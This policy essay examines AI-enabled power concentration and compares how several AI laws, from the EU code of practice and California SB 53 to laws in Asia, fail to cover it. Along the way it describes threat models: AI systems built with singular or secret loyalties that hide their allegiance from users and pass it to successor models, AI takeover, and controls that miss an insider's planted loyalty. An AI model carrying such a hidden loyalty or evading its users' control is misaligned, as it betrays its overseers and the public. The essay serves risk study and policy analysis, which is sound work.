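# Why national AI laws do not address AI-enabled power concentration

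## What is AI-enabled power concentration?

AI-enabled power concentration occurs when a small group of people uses advanced artificial intelligence to gain or keep largely unchecked power over everyone else. The group might be a president and a few aides, the head of an AI company, some generals, or an alliance among them. They might break the law, as in a coup, or act legally throughout.

Few people work on AI-enabled power concentration, and most of the writing dedicated to it dates from 2025 and 2026. The fullest introduction is *Extreme power concentration*, which Rose Hadshar wrote for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. It notes that power is already very unequal, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections. But no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live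 in electoral democracies. Hadshar's concern is a far more extreme concentration, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hobbs, likewise describes unprecedented power in very few hands, with the majority disempowered.

### Three neighbouring risks

The best-known danger from advanced AI is AI takeover, in which AI systems escape human control and pursue goals that nobody meant them to have. Alignment research tries to prevent this by making AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. Power concentration can happen even if alignment succeeds, because a perfectly aligned system controlled by a would-be dictator would do what the dictator wants. The two risks partly overlap, since capabilities that would let a misaligned system seize power would also let its owner do so, and audits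 that look for tampering with a system's goals guard against both.

AI-enabled power concentration is different from concentration in the AI market. Two firms could dominate the sale of AI services, overcharge their customers and shut out rivals while elections, courts and newspapers carried on as before. A president could also use AI to stay in office illegally in a country where five AI companies compete fiercely. Market dominance matters here mainly because a firm with no close rival, or a government that controls that firm, could use its lead for political ends.

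Power concentration also differs from misuse by outsiders, such as a terrorist who uses an AI system to help make a biological weapon. Wider access to powerful systems increases the risk of misuse but reduces the risk of power concentration. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had the dangerous capabilities. So a rule that reserves the strongest systems for a few vetted users may well stop terrorists but also strengthen those users relative to everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists AI takeover, highly destructive technologies and power-concentrating mechanisms as separate challenges.

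### The check that human cooperation provides

Rulers have always needed soldiers who will shoot when ordered, officials who will carry out decrees, and workers who will turn up and pay their taxes. Any of them can refuse, and a leader who expects refusal has to bargain or hold back. This check exists even without a constitution, but constitutions rely on it heavily. For example, a court ruling against a president has force only because officials and officers treat it as binding.

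The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and running Amazon takes 1.5 million. 80,000 Hours points out that whoever leads an undertaking of that size must convince the staff that it is good, or at least acceptable. Coups need fewer people. A few battalions have been enough on several occasions, but the plotters then had to persuade the rest of the armed forces to cooperate by not intervening. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies.

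An AI-enabled coup is an illegal seizure of state power in which AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters. AI that can do the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators would remove the need for their cooperation. It would have to replace only enough coercive and administrative labour, not all human labour. The risk therefore depends heavily on how far and how carefully armed forces automate. Hadshar hopes that they will be cautious, but fears that competition or a great-power conflict could rush them.

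The same dependence has shaped ordinary politics. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests in a stable way only because they needed human participation to function. Voting and consumer choice are the visible controls, but a government that depends on its citizens' taxes also has a selfish reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It would lose that reason if AI companies supplied nearly all its revenue.

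Losing the check would also make a regime harder to remove. Strikes and uprisings work because people have labour to withhold and some force to exert, and they would have neither in a fully automated economy with a fully automated army. Even a dictator's death, which has historically brought change fairly dependably, might not help if AI systems kept governing by the dictator's values. Making one's power hard or impossible to remove, by legal or illegal means, is called entrenchment.

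### Three mechanisms for a coup

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. The report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three mechanisms through which such a coup could happen.

**Singular loyalty** means openly building AI systems to put obedience to one person or office above the law. For example, a government might procure military AI that follows the head of state's orders without exception. This could pass for an ordinary chain of command, since armies are supposed to obey their commander. But a human officer can refuse an illegal order, and may have a duty to, while the AI would carry it out. This mechanism favours people who already hold office and is suited to a self-coup, in which a sitting leader illegally seizes further powers. South Korea's president attempted a self-coup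 in December 2024 and failed.

A **secret loyalty** is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person or group. 80,000 Hours compares such systems to human spies, because they would appear to behave as intended while serving someone else's ends. The people who control a system's development are best placed to create a secret loyalty, so the main worry is AI companies, though foreign adversaries or a faction inside the state could also try. Detection would matter most, and be hardest, at a company with far better AI than anyone else, because inspectors would have weaker tools than the company. Since AI systems increasingly help build their successors, a secret loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached systems that a government or army relied on.

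**Exclusive access** means that a few people can use AI far more powerful than anyone else's. This may be a problem even if the systems are entirely obedient and have no hidden motives, because their owners could draw on superhuman planning, persuasion, cyber capabilities or weapons development while everyone else relied on older models. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. In the most extreme case, a group outmatches a whole country. Hadshar admits that this idea sounds "even more sci-fi" than an automated military coup, and it probably requires a very large and sudden jump in capability.

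These mechanisms reinforce one another, since exclusive access makes a secret loyalty easier to plant and harder to find. Seizing one government would still fall short of the most extreme outcome, in which a single institution makes all the world's important decisions. No institution does so today, so a successful coup might be only one of many steps toward that outcome.

### Slower routes through money and information

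Power could also concentrate without a coup. One economic route is the loss of incentive already described, in which elections continue but are too slow, and too distorted by lobbying and misinformation, to steer events. Another is for a country or company to outgrow the rest of the world. A company that began with 1% of world output and doubled in size every year, while everyone else grew at 3%, would hold 99% after about 14 years. At 30% annual growth, it would need about 40 years. The company would have to keep its monopoly on the best AI throughout, and 80,000 Hours accepts that complications of this sort make the outcome less likely. In a more speculative variant, the leader in AI reaches space first and claims its resources.

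The informational routes weaken everyone else's ability to notice power being concentrated and object to it. Companies and governments may develop their strongest AI in secret, or events may move too fast for people without the best AI to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers whose advice is biased, by design or through carelessness, towards the firms that built them. A group with better AI could also tailor its lobbying to each legislator. Hadshar considers these routes the least studied part of the problem and doubts that they could produce extreme concentration alone. They matter because most people, including most powerful people, would want to stop the other routes if they noticed them in time.

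The profile uses a fictional scenario to show how AI-enabled power concentration might happen. An American company, Apex AI, automates its own research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a classified council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its advisers, data analysis and security systems. When the president proposes blocking a merger that would give one firm 60% of the computing power behind American AI, the council's models forecast economic collapse and the proposal fails. By 2035 the executives could seize control outright but have no need to, and a prosecutor would struggle to identify when anyone committed a crime.

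In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Hadshar described an even milder version, in which elections continue and candidates compete by offering material benefits, but a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, contrasts this with the deliberate power grabs that many people focus on. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a borderline case. They think humans could gradually lose influence without anyone coordinating to seek power, which may leave institutions that no longer need people and no small group in charge of them.

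### Who could do it, and how likely is it?

A head of government commands the state's forces and agencies, and a company leader controls the AI systems. Military officials have weapons and could act against the government they serve. A government and a company acting together would have nearly everything they need for a coup.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published in Forethought's newsletter in November 2026 by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), is the most detailed public attempt to estimate how likely these outcomes are. It gives about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human experts) arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment. If there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, the overall probability is 11 or 12%, plus any chance of the same outcome in cases where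 an assumption fails.

Most of the 23% involves heads of government. The two routes to which nonplus gives the most weight are an autocracy pulling ahead of the democratic countries in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes led by company leaders add up to about 8%. By nonplus's own account, the estimates mix gut judgement with a simple model whose inputs are also gut judgements, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The low ranking of company leaders is better supported, because nonplus gives a reason that others can examine: a company's home government would probably notice the company growing stronger and could step in.

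*Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that governments would keep those means. Cotra argues that as AI gets better at finding software flaws, committing fraud or operating weapons, police forces and armies will need similarly strong AI to defend against it. Several companies could supply it now, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another. But if AI enormously speeds up AI research, a gap of a few months would become a much larger gap in capability. If a month of research yielded as much progress as a year does now, a three-month lead would equal three years of progress at today's pace. The leading company's systems might then be so strong that only other systems from that company could defend against them.

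From there Cotra sees two ways for the company to hold power over the state. It could sell its AI to the government while training it to put the company's values or the chief executive's orders first, as if the state were staffed by foreign double agents. Or it could sell to nobody and use its AI to develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Both depend on a fast feedback loop, which Cotra claims only is plausible. Slower progress would give the government time to react. Linch, a commenter on the essay, thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalise the AI companies, with the executive branch deciding what the systems are loyal to. That would remove the threat from the company but create the risk that nonplus ranks highest, which comes from the head of government.

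### Reasons for doubt

All of this assumes that AI will become much more powerful, which may not happen. Skills such as persuasion may have a low ceiling, or the feedback loop in AI research may fade. These doubts have weakened during 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI had been "advancing drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. Amodei has a commercial interest in the subject, and rahulxyz (2026) quotes the passage in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* to argue that people should ignore what AI companies say about risk. Faster progress also doesn't necessarily give one firm a runaway lead.

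Rivals may keep pace with the leading AI company, as they have so far. Competition could keep strong models available to ordinary customers, and a shift away from expensive training runs could let more companies reach the frontier. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes "not much" among its possible outcomes, in which bottlenecks slow progress, competitors soon catch up and governments cope easily. These possibilities are a good answer to fears about a single company, but a weaker answer to fears about a head of government, who may be able to give orders to every AI company in the country at once.

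The hope that institutions will adapt is the hardest to assess. Powerful people have a lot to lose and will resist newcomers if they can tell what is going on. Would-be usurpers may also hesitate, for fear that their AI would turn on them. Citizens benefit from the technology too. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes AI as a crucial tool of repression, but one that also helps activists to organise and makes corruption much harder to hide. In *AI and democracy*, Lionel Page (2026) imagines citizens using AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements, but he also describes a darker scenario close to Orwell's *1984*. Exposure and protest, however, have usually worked by swaying people whose cooperation the ruler needed, and automation could remove that need. 80,000 Hours also lists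 the default regulatory response among the reasons why power might stay distributed, but the strength of that reason depends on what the laws contain.

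## Do any national AI laws cover it?

No major AI law specifically requires companies or governments to prevent AI-enabled power concentration. An official code of practice, which AI companies can follow to comply with the European Union's AI Act, does use the phrase "concentration of power". Companies that sign the code must consider the risk, but they have a lot of freedom to decide whether it applies to their models. Elsewhere, the closest provisions concern civil liberties, economic competition, the ownership of AI companies or democratic debate.

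Laws on the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, tend to define a set of harms and require developers to assess those harms, publish plans for managing them and report incidents. Developers have no duty under such a law to look for harms outside the definition, however serious. The definitions therefore matter much more than opening statements about democracy or the public good, which create no duties by themselves.

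### How the EU defines systemic risk

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65), which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) quotes, defines this as a risk specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning the businesses that supply, adapt and build on a model.

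A coup would harm public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The definition doesn't limit systemic risks to accidents or misuse by outsiders, so the European AI Office, which supervises these providers, could argue that power concentration qualifies. But the definition is too broad for a company to work out from it what to test for. The code provides that detail for a small group of firms. Its drafting chairs said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, in a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

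Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model helps to cause attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
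- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to distort people's beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Harmful manipulation is the risk in the code closest to power concentration. Its possible targets include large populations and "high-stakes decision-makers", and the code acknowledges that such manipulation could undermine democratic processes. It would cover a group using AI to deceive legislators one by one. Loss of control does not cover AI systems that carry out a president's coup as ordered.

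### What "concentration of power" obliges a signatory to do

Appendix 1.1 of the code contains a longer list of example risks, ranging from major accidents to privacy and non-human welfare. The list includes risks to democratic processes and "risks from concentration of power". Signatories commit to drawing on these examples when they list the risks their model might pose.

The signatory analyses the nature and sources of each risk on that list and decides which ones are systemic for its model. If it decides that power concentration is one of them, it follows the same process as for the four compulsory risks. It writes scenarios, evaluates the model, estimates the risk and judges whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It reports its work to the AI Office. If the signatory instead decides that power concentration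 is not a systemic risk of its model, it has no further duty to analyse or reduce that risk.

A company that took the exercise seriously would find it hard to stop there. The code lists features that count towards treating a risk as systemic: the risk grows with a model's capabilities, can materialise quickly, is hard to reverse, and lets a few actors do disproportionate harm. An AI-enabled coup has all of these features. The code's list of risk sources includes long-range planning, the ability to automate AI research, and "lawlessness", a tendency to act without reasonable regard to legal duties, which comes close to describing AI with a singular loyalty. Signatories also agree to interpret the appendix in good faith, taking account of how likely and severe a harm is.

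Other features of the code make it easier for signatories to set the risk aside. The code does not define concentration of power, so a signatory could take it to mean market dominance alone. The value-chain condition suits harms that spread through a product better than harms caused by a small group using the model inside the company. The code does take a provider's own use of its model into account, but it requires the full assessment before a model goes on the market and on certain later occasions. A company that kept its best model for itself might therefore not have to do the assessment until late, if ever. Signatories also write their own criteria for deciding which risks are acceptable.

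The people who assess whether a company's leaders could abuse a model work for those leaders, which is also a conflict of interest. The code's glossary does include senior management among its examples of insider threats, alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Companies must also describe whether and through what process governments influence their decisions to develop, release or use a model. An honest answer could reveal a pact between a company and a head of government. Employees might reveal one too, but the chairs warned that EU law left gaps in whistleblower protection, and they recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office.

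METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for a hypothetical developer (METR, 2025). The framework lists concentration of power as an example of a risk to review, in the same sentence as critical infrastructure and non-human welfare. A real company could copy that sentence and still conclude that its model posed no systemic risk of this kind.

Without new legislation, the AI Office could make such a conclusion harder to defend. When signatories compile their lists, they must take into account relevant information the Office sends them, so the Office could tell them that it regards AI-enabled coups as a serious possibility and expects to see scenarios. Companies could still choose not to sign the code, although the Act requires them to assess systemic risk either way. The duties fall on providers of models, not on ministers or generals, and the Act exempts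 military, defence and national security uses.

### California and New York count deaths and dollars

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It applies to developers of models that take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk", and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

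The statute's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by size and by type. A developer's model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

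- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Most coups would fall outside this definition. South Korea's failed self-coup lasted about six hours and killed nobody. A successful AI-enabled coup might also kill nobody if soldiers and officials saw that resistance was hopeless, and it need not destroy much property. The definition does not count the loss of a democracy as an injury or property damage. A deadlier coup could meet the threshold, but it would also have to involve conduct on the list. The clause on unsupervised crimes would not apply if the plotters supervised their AI systems closely, and the clause on evading control would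 not apply if the systems obeyed them.

The clause on evading control could cover some secret loyalties. If a company sold the army a system that secretly obeyed the company's chief executive, the system might be evading its user's control, though not its developer's. Even then, the clause would apply only if the developer foresaw mass casualties or a billion dollars of loss from one incident. Power that accumulated gradually through markets or biased advice might never produce a single incident.

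SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government. A California Assembly analysis confirms the exclusion, and another from the California Legislature shows that lawmakers added it by amendment. The same set of changes dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The exclusion applies to entrenchment by legal means, though not to an illegal coup, and in a crisis people may disagree about whether a president's order is lawful. An article in Tech Policy Press objects more generally that lawful federal activity can be dangerous, and cites atomic bomb tests in Nevada.

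Some of the statute's duties would help indirectly. Large developers must explain how they protect the weights of their unreleased models (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) against unauthorised changes by insiders as well as outsiders. This protection could stop a rogue engineer from planting a secret loyalty, but it would do little against a chief executive who could authorise the change. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. State officials therefore learn something about systems that the public has not seen, but the summaries cover only risks that meet the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.

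The definition also affects whistleblowers. Tech Policy Press argues that it sets the standard too high, because employees would have to show a foreseeable and material risk of harm on this scale rather than a good-faith concern. An engineer might find strong signs of a secret loyalty without being able to show how it would injure 50 people. California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and their developers, but it is not required to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

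New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines catastrophic risk as California's law does, with the same thresholds and exclusion for lawful federal activity. It also defines a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so a government agency that trained its own frontier model would have no duties under the Act.

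New York also requires large AI developers to disclose who owns them. They must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and renew it every two years or whenever the model changes hands. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the previous five years. For a publicly traded company the threshold is 50%, so a founder who controlled the company through special voting shares might not be listed. The statement would also not show who can give orders to the models. But the office must publish an annual report from 2028 and can recommend changes to any part of the Act, so it could propose a wider definition of catastrophic risk.

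### Federal bills and promises

The broadest wording in Congress is in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its models and would pay at least $1 million a day.

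The programme would collect data on how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines to include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The definition sets no minimum death toll or dollar amount and does not specify who must cause the erosion. An evaluator could reasonably ask whether a government might use a model to monitor and suppress its opponents. Read literally, the "and" might mean that all three must erode together, but the bill elsewhere treats threats to competition and to civil liberties as separate matters for evaluation.

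Other parts of the bill treat the danger as coming from the government's enemies. The bill counts weaponisation only when the risk comes from a foreign adversary, a foreign terrorist organisation or "another adversary of the United States Government". That wording might cover a company leader plotting a coup, but hardly a sitting president. The bill also requires the Energy Department to develop options for managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". So an agency that reports to the president could hold the weights of every American frontier model and recommend that the state take over the companies. Congress would receive the programme's findings and could object, but the bill doesn't limit how the executive may use the models it obtains.

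The executive branch already has considerable influence over frontier models. In June 2026 it used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on their security before allowing their release, according to Fortune (2026). In August the White House and several AI companies reviewed a voluntary framework for evaluating models, which the White House declined to publish. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Outsiders can't check whether the framework addresses abuse of power by officials. Delaying a dangerous model may well be sensible, but a government that decides when everyone else gets the best AI could use that authority to keep exclusive access for itself and a few companies.

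Anthropic's proposal would put tighter limits on this kind of intervention. In October 2026 Politico reported that the company had presented lawmakers with a confidential draft bill. According to Tech Times UK's summary of that report, *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), the government could seek to block a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. This list is narrower than California's because it leaves out murder, extortion and theft by a model acting without human supervision, and it refers to the developer's control but not the user's. It therefore seems not to cover a model that is sold to an army but secretly loyal to its developer.

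Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. They would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk to the department, which could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model's release or use. Other federal agencies could not suspend a model under the framework. The need for a court order would give AI companies some protection from a president who wanted to punish them. But the same restriction would protect a company that was gathering power in a way not on the list. The draft would also override some state rules on disclosure, incident reporting and outside evaluation, which might weaken the limited transparency that California and New York now require.

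The federal government's most prominent commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is not a law and creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But a constitution limits the government, while all the accord's safeguards are for companies to carry out.

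Each company promises four layers of control: monitoring of its models, an internal team to check the monitoring, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. The risks mentioned are cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats, and models that hack or access systems in unintended ways. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes the accord as requiring checks that the controls are "operating as intended". That standard offers little protection when the intention is the problem. If a chief executive had ordered a secret loyalty built into a model, the company's controls might work as designed without ever testing for it.

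The board committee is the part of the accord most useful for preventing power concentration. Independent directors who receive reports directly from auditors could restrain a chief executive, at least if the executive doesn't also control the board. But the auditors would need to look for hidden loyalties, which the accord doesn't mention. The signatories say that turning these steps into law may make sense "over time". If Congress did so without adding to the list of risks, the statute would have the same gap.

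### Laws in Asia and Italy

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, forbid providers from generating content that incites subversion of state power, the overthrow of the socialist system or separatism. These rules concern political power, but they protect incumbents instead of constraining them. They would prohibit AI that helped citizens organise against the Communist Party, but not the Party leadership's use of AI to watch those citizens. The Measures also forbid companies from using advantages in algorithms, data or platforms to create monopolies, which is an ordinary competition rule. They apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't cover systems that a ministry or company keeps for its own use.

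South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, just over three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. The Act, in force since January 2026, sets rules for "high-impact" uses of AI in fields such as health care, hiring, lending and public services, and requires safety measures for models above a computing threshold. The risks it lists do not include misuse of AI by a president. A committee had approved the text in November, before Yoon's attempted self-coup, so the omission doesn't show that lawmakers considered this risk and rejected it. The Act also exempts AI used only for national defence or national security, and a presidential decree specifies what the exemption covers. The president therefore has a say in how far the law applies to the security services.

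Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, mainly encourages research and use. It mentions crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse. Businesses must cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and offer guidance, but the Act contains no penalties. It also creates an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister. This is a normal way to coordinate policy, but the Act adds no special check on how a prime minister might use AI.

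Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, sorts AI systems by risk and bans certain uses, including exploiting vulnerable groups and spreading fake content that could seriously harm national security or public order. Like China's rules, the ban on fake content treats the state as the party that needs protection. The law exempts AI used solely for defence, security or cryptography, so it leaves out the agencies that a ruler would most want to automate.

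Italy's AI law of September 2025 comes closer to the subject than any of these. One of its general principles is that the use of AI must not harm the democratic conduct of institutional and political life, or expose democratic debate to unlawful interference by anyone. The words "by anyone" would include officials and company leaders. But the law attaches no specific test, reporting duty or penalty to the principle, and it excludes national security and defence activities. The principle might help a court interpret other rules, but it would not require a company to look for secret loyalties in its AI or stop a government from buying AI that obeyed one person.

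### The texts side by side

| Instrument | Main risks listed | Who has duties | Is the state exempt? | Nearest to power concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Providers of the most advanced models; signing the code is voluntary | Yes, for military, defence and national security uses | "Concentration of power" as an example risk to consider |
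| California SB 53 | Weapons, cyberattacks, unsupervised crimes, evading control | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Excludes lawful federal activity | Reports on internal use; evading a user's control |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same as California | Same, but nongovernmental bodies only | Excludes lawful federal activity; agencies have no duties | Disclosure of major owners |
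| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Loss of control, weaponisation, infrastructure, scheming by AI | Developers above 10^26 operations | No express exemption, but no limits on the state's own use | Erosion of civil liberties and economic competition |
| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, evading control | AI developers and their evaluators | No exemption reported | Court order needed to block a model |
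| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, unintended hacking | Six companies, voluntarily | The state makes no comparable promises | Independent board committee |
| China's generative AI measures | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, discrimination, false content | Providers of services to the public | Systems not offered to the public fall outside | Ban on abusing data or algorithms to create monopolies |
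| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Harm from high-impact uses, safety of large models | AI businesses | Yes, for defence and national security | Rules on AI in public services |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Crime, data leaks, copyright infringement | Government and businesses, without penalties | No specific exemption, but no binding limits either | Investigation of cases that harm people's rights |
| Vietnam's AI law | Manipulation, exploitation, harmful fake content | Developers, suppliers, deployers and users | Yes, for defence, security and cryptography | Ban on deceptive manipulation |
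| Italy's AI law | Harm to rights, safety and democratic life | Mostly public bodies, professionals and employers | Yes, for national security and defence | Principle protecting democratic life |

### How strong a claim the texts support

Some AI laws and official guidance touch on the risk. The EU's code mentions concentration of power, and Italy's law protects democratic life in general terms. The EU's definition of systemic risk is also broad enough to include an AI-enabled coup if regulators choose to read it that way. Many other countries have their own AI laws or bills, so the evidence supports conclusions only about the regimes discussed here.

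As of December 2026, none of these instruments includes AI-enabled power concentration among the harms that developers must always assess. None has a specific, binding rule that requires anyone to test AI systems for secret loyalties, forbids governments from acquiring AI that obeys one leader over the law, or limits how far a small group may keep the most powerful systems to itself.

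## Why have lawmakers left it out?

Experts on AI risk rank concentrated power among the most serious dangers from AI, but AI laws and policies seldom mention it. Two projects led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a survey of experts and a classification of documents, can be compared because they sort risks into the same 24 categories.

### What the experts fear

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies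 carried on as before, and once assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risk.

The category closest to AI-enabled power concentration is "power centralization". Its average severity was 3.47 out of 5, fourth of the 24 risks and 0.02 points below the three that tied for first. Under business as usual, the experts gave it an 18.0% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years (95% confidence interval 12.1 to 24.8%). With mitigation, their estimate fell to 11%, one of five that stayed above 10%. The researchers also asked every participant to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of participants, and power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5%.

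These figures cover a broader risk than an AI-enabled coup. The category includes any AI-driven concentration of "power and resources" that leads to unfairly shared benefits and greater inequality, so ordinary market dominance counts. Of the five comments that the researchers published as representative, one describes a scenario in which a government buys data from AI companies for surveillance. The others concern the stock market, the global South, asset prices and the squeezing out of start-ups, and none mentions a coup. Financial losses above $100 billion would also be enough to count as a catastrophe. On the study's scale of harm to democracy, an authoritarian takeover counts only as "severe", one level below catastrophic, which requires global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in.

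Only 80 of the participants reported expertise in power centralization. People who volunteer for such surveys may also be more worried than their colleagues, and Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often rate extreme outcomes as more likely than skilled forecasters do. These biases probably inflate the percentages for all 24 risks, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages themselves.

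### Twenty-one documents out of 684

The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to classify about 1,000 documents in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and policies kept by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Power centralization was among the five risks that the fewest documents covered, along with environmental harm, the devaluation of human effort, interactions among many AI agents, and the welfare of AI systems.

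*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, September 2026) is a closer analysis of 684 US federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026. The sample mixes enacted laws with bills, executive orders and agency guidance. Of these documents, 663 did not mention power centralization, 20 mentioned it in a few sentences at most without describing any specific measure, and only one described measures in detail.

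The table compares these counts with the Delphi results. It lists the five risks that the experts still put above 10% with mitigation, plus AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to loss of control.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with mitigation | Federal documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 12% | 123 | 40 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 12% | 112 | 48 |
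| Environmental harm | 12% | 38 | 2 |
| Inequality and unemployment | 11% | 36 | 7 |
| Power centralization | 11% | 21 | 1 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 9% | 38 | 10 |

The experts rated the top five risks almost equally likely to cause a catastrophe. Yet federal documents mention dangerous capabilities and weapons roughly three to six times as often as environmental harm, inequality or power centralization, and usually in more detail. The same causes may well keep power concentration and the other social and economic risks out of the documents, so an explanation that applies only to power concentration is less plausible.

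The counts are rough. The MIT researchers and CSET chose the classifying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has not finished a systematic validation. The model tended to record coverage wherever a document used the language of governance, so even 21 may be too many. The appendix to the federal study also swaps the descriptions of weapons and fraud. If the counts are swapped as well, the figure for weapons should be 160, which would widen the gap.

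AGORA consists mostly of American documents and usually leaves out general laws, such as those on treason or monopolies. Many of its documents, such as one on research fellowships in hydrology, are also too narrow to be expected to address power concentration. Its categories also divide the subject awkwardly. Surveillance, censorship and propaganda that aim to manipulate politics have a separate category, which 130 federal documents mention and 50 cover in detail. Some of those documents may well restrict methods that a would-be autocrat would use. But a document about sharing the benefits of AI more fairly could count as covering power centralization without mentioning political power.

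### Is the idea too new or too speculative?

Lawmakers rarely record why they left something out of a law, so every explanation for the gap is an inference. The best available test of an explanation is whether it correctly predicts what the legal texts contain.

The simplest explanation is that the idea is new. Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups in April 2025, and the federal sample ended nine months later. Several enacted documents in the sample took more than a year to get from proposal to law, and one took 664 days, so Congress could hardly have enacted a response in time.

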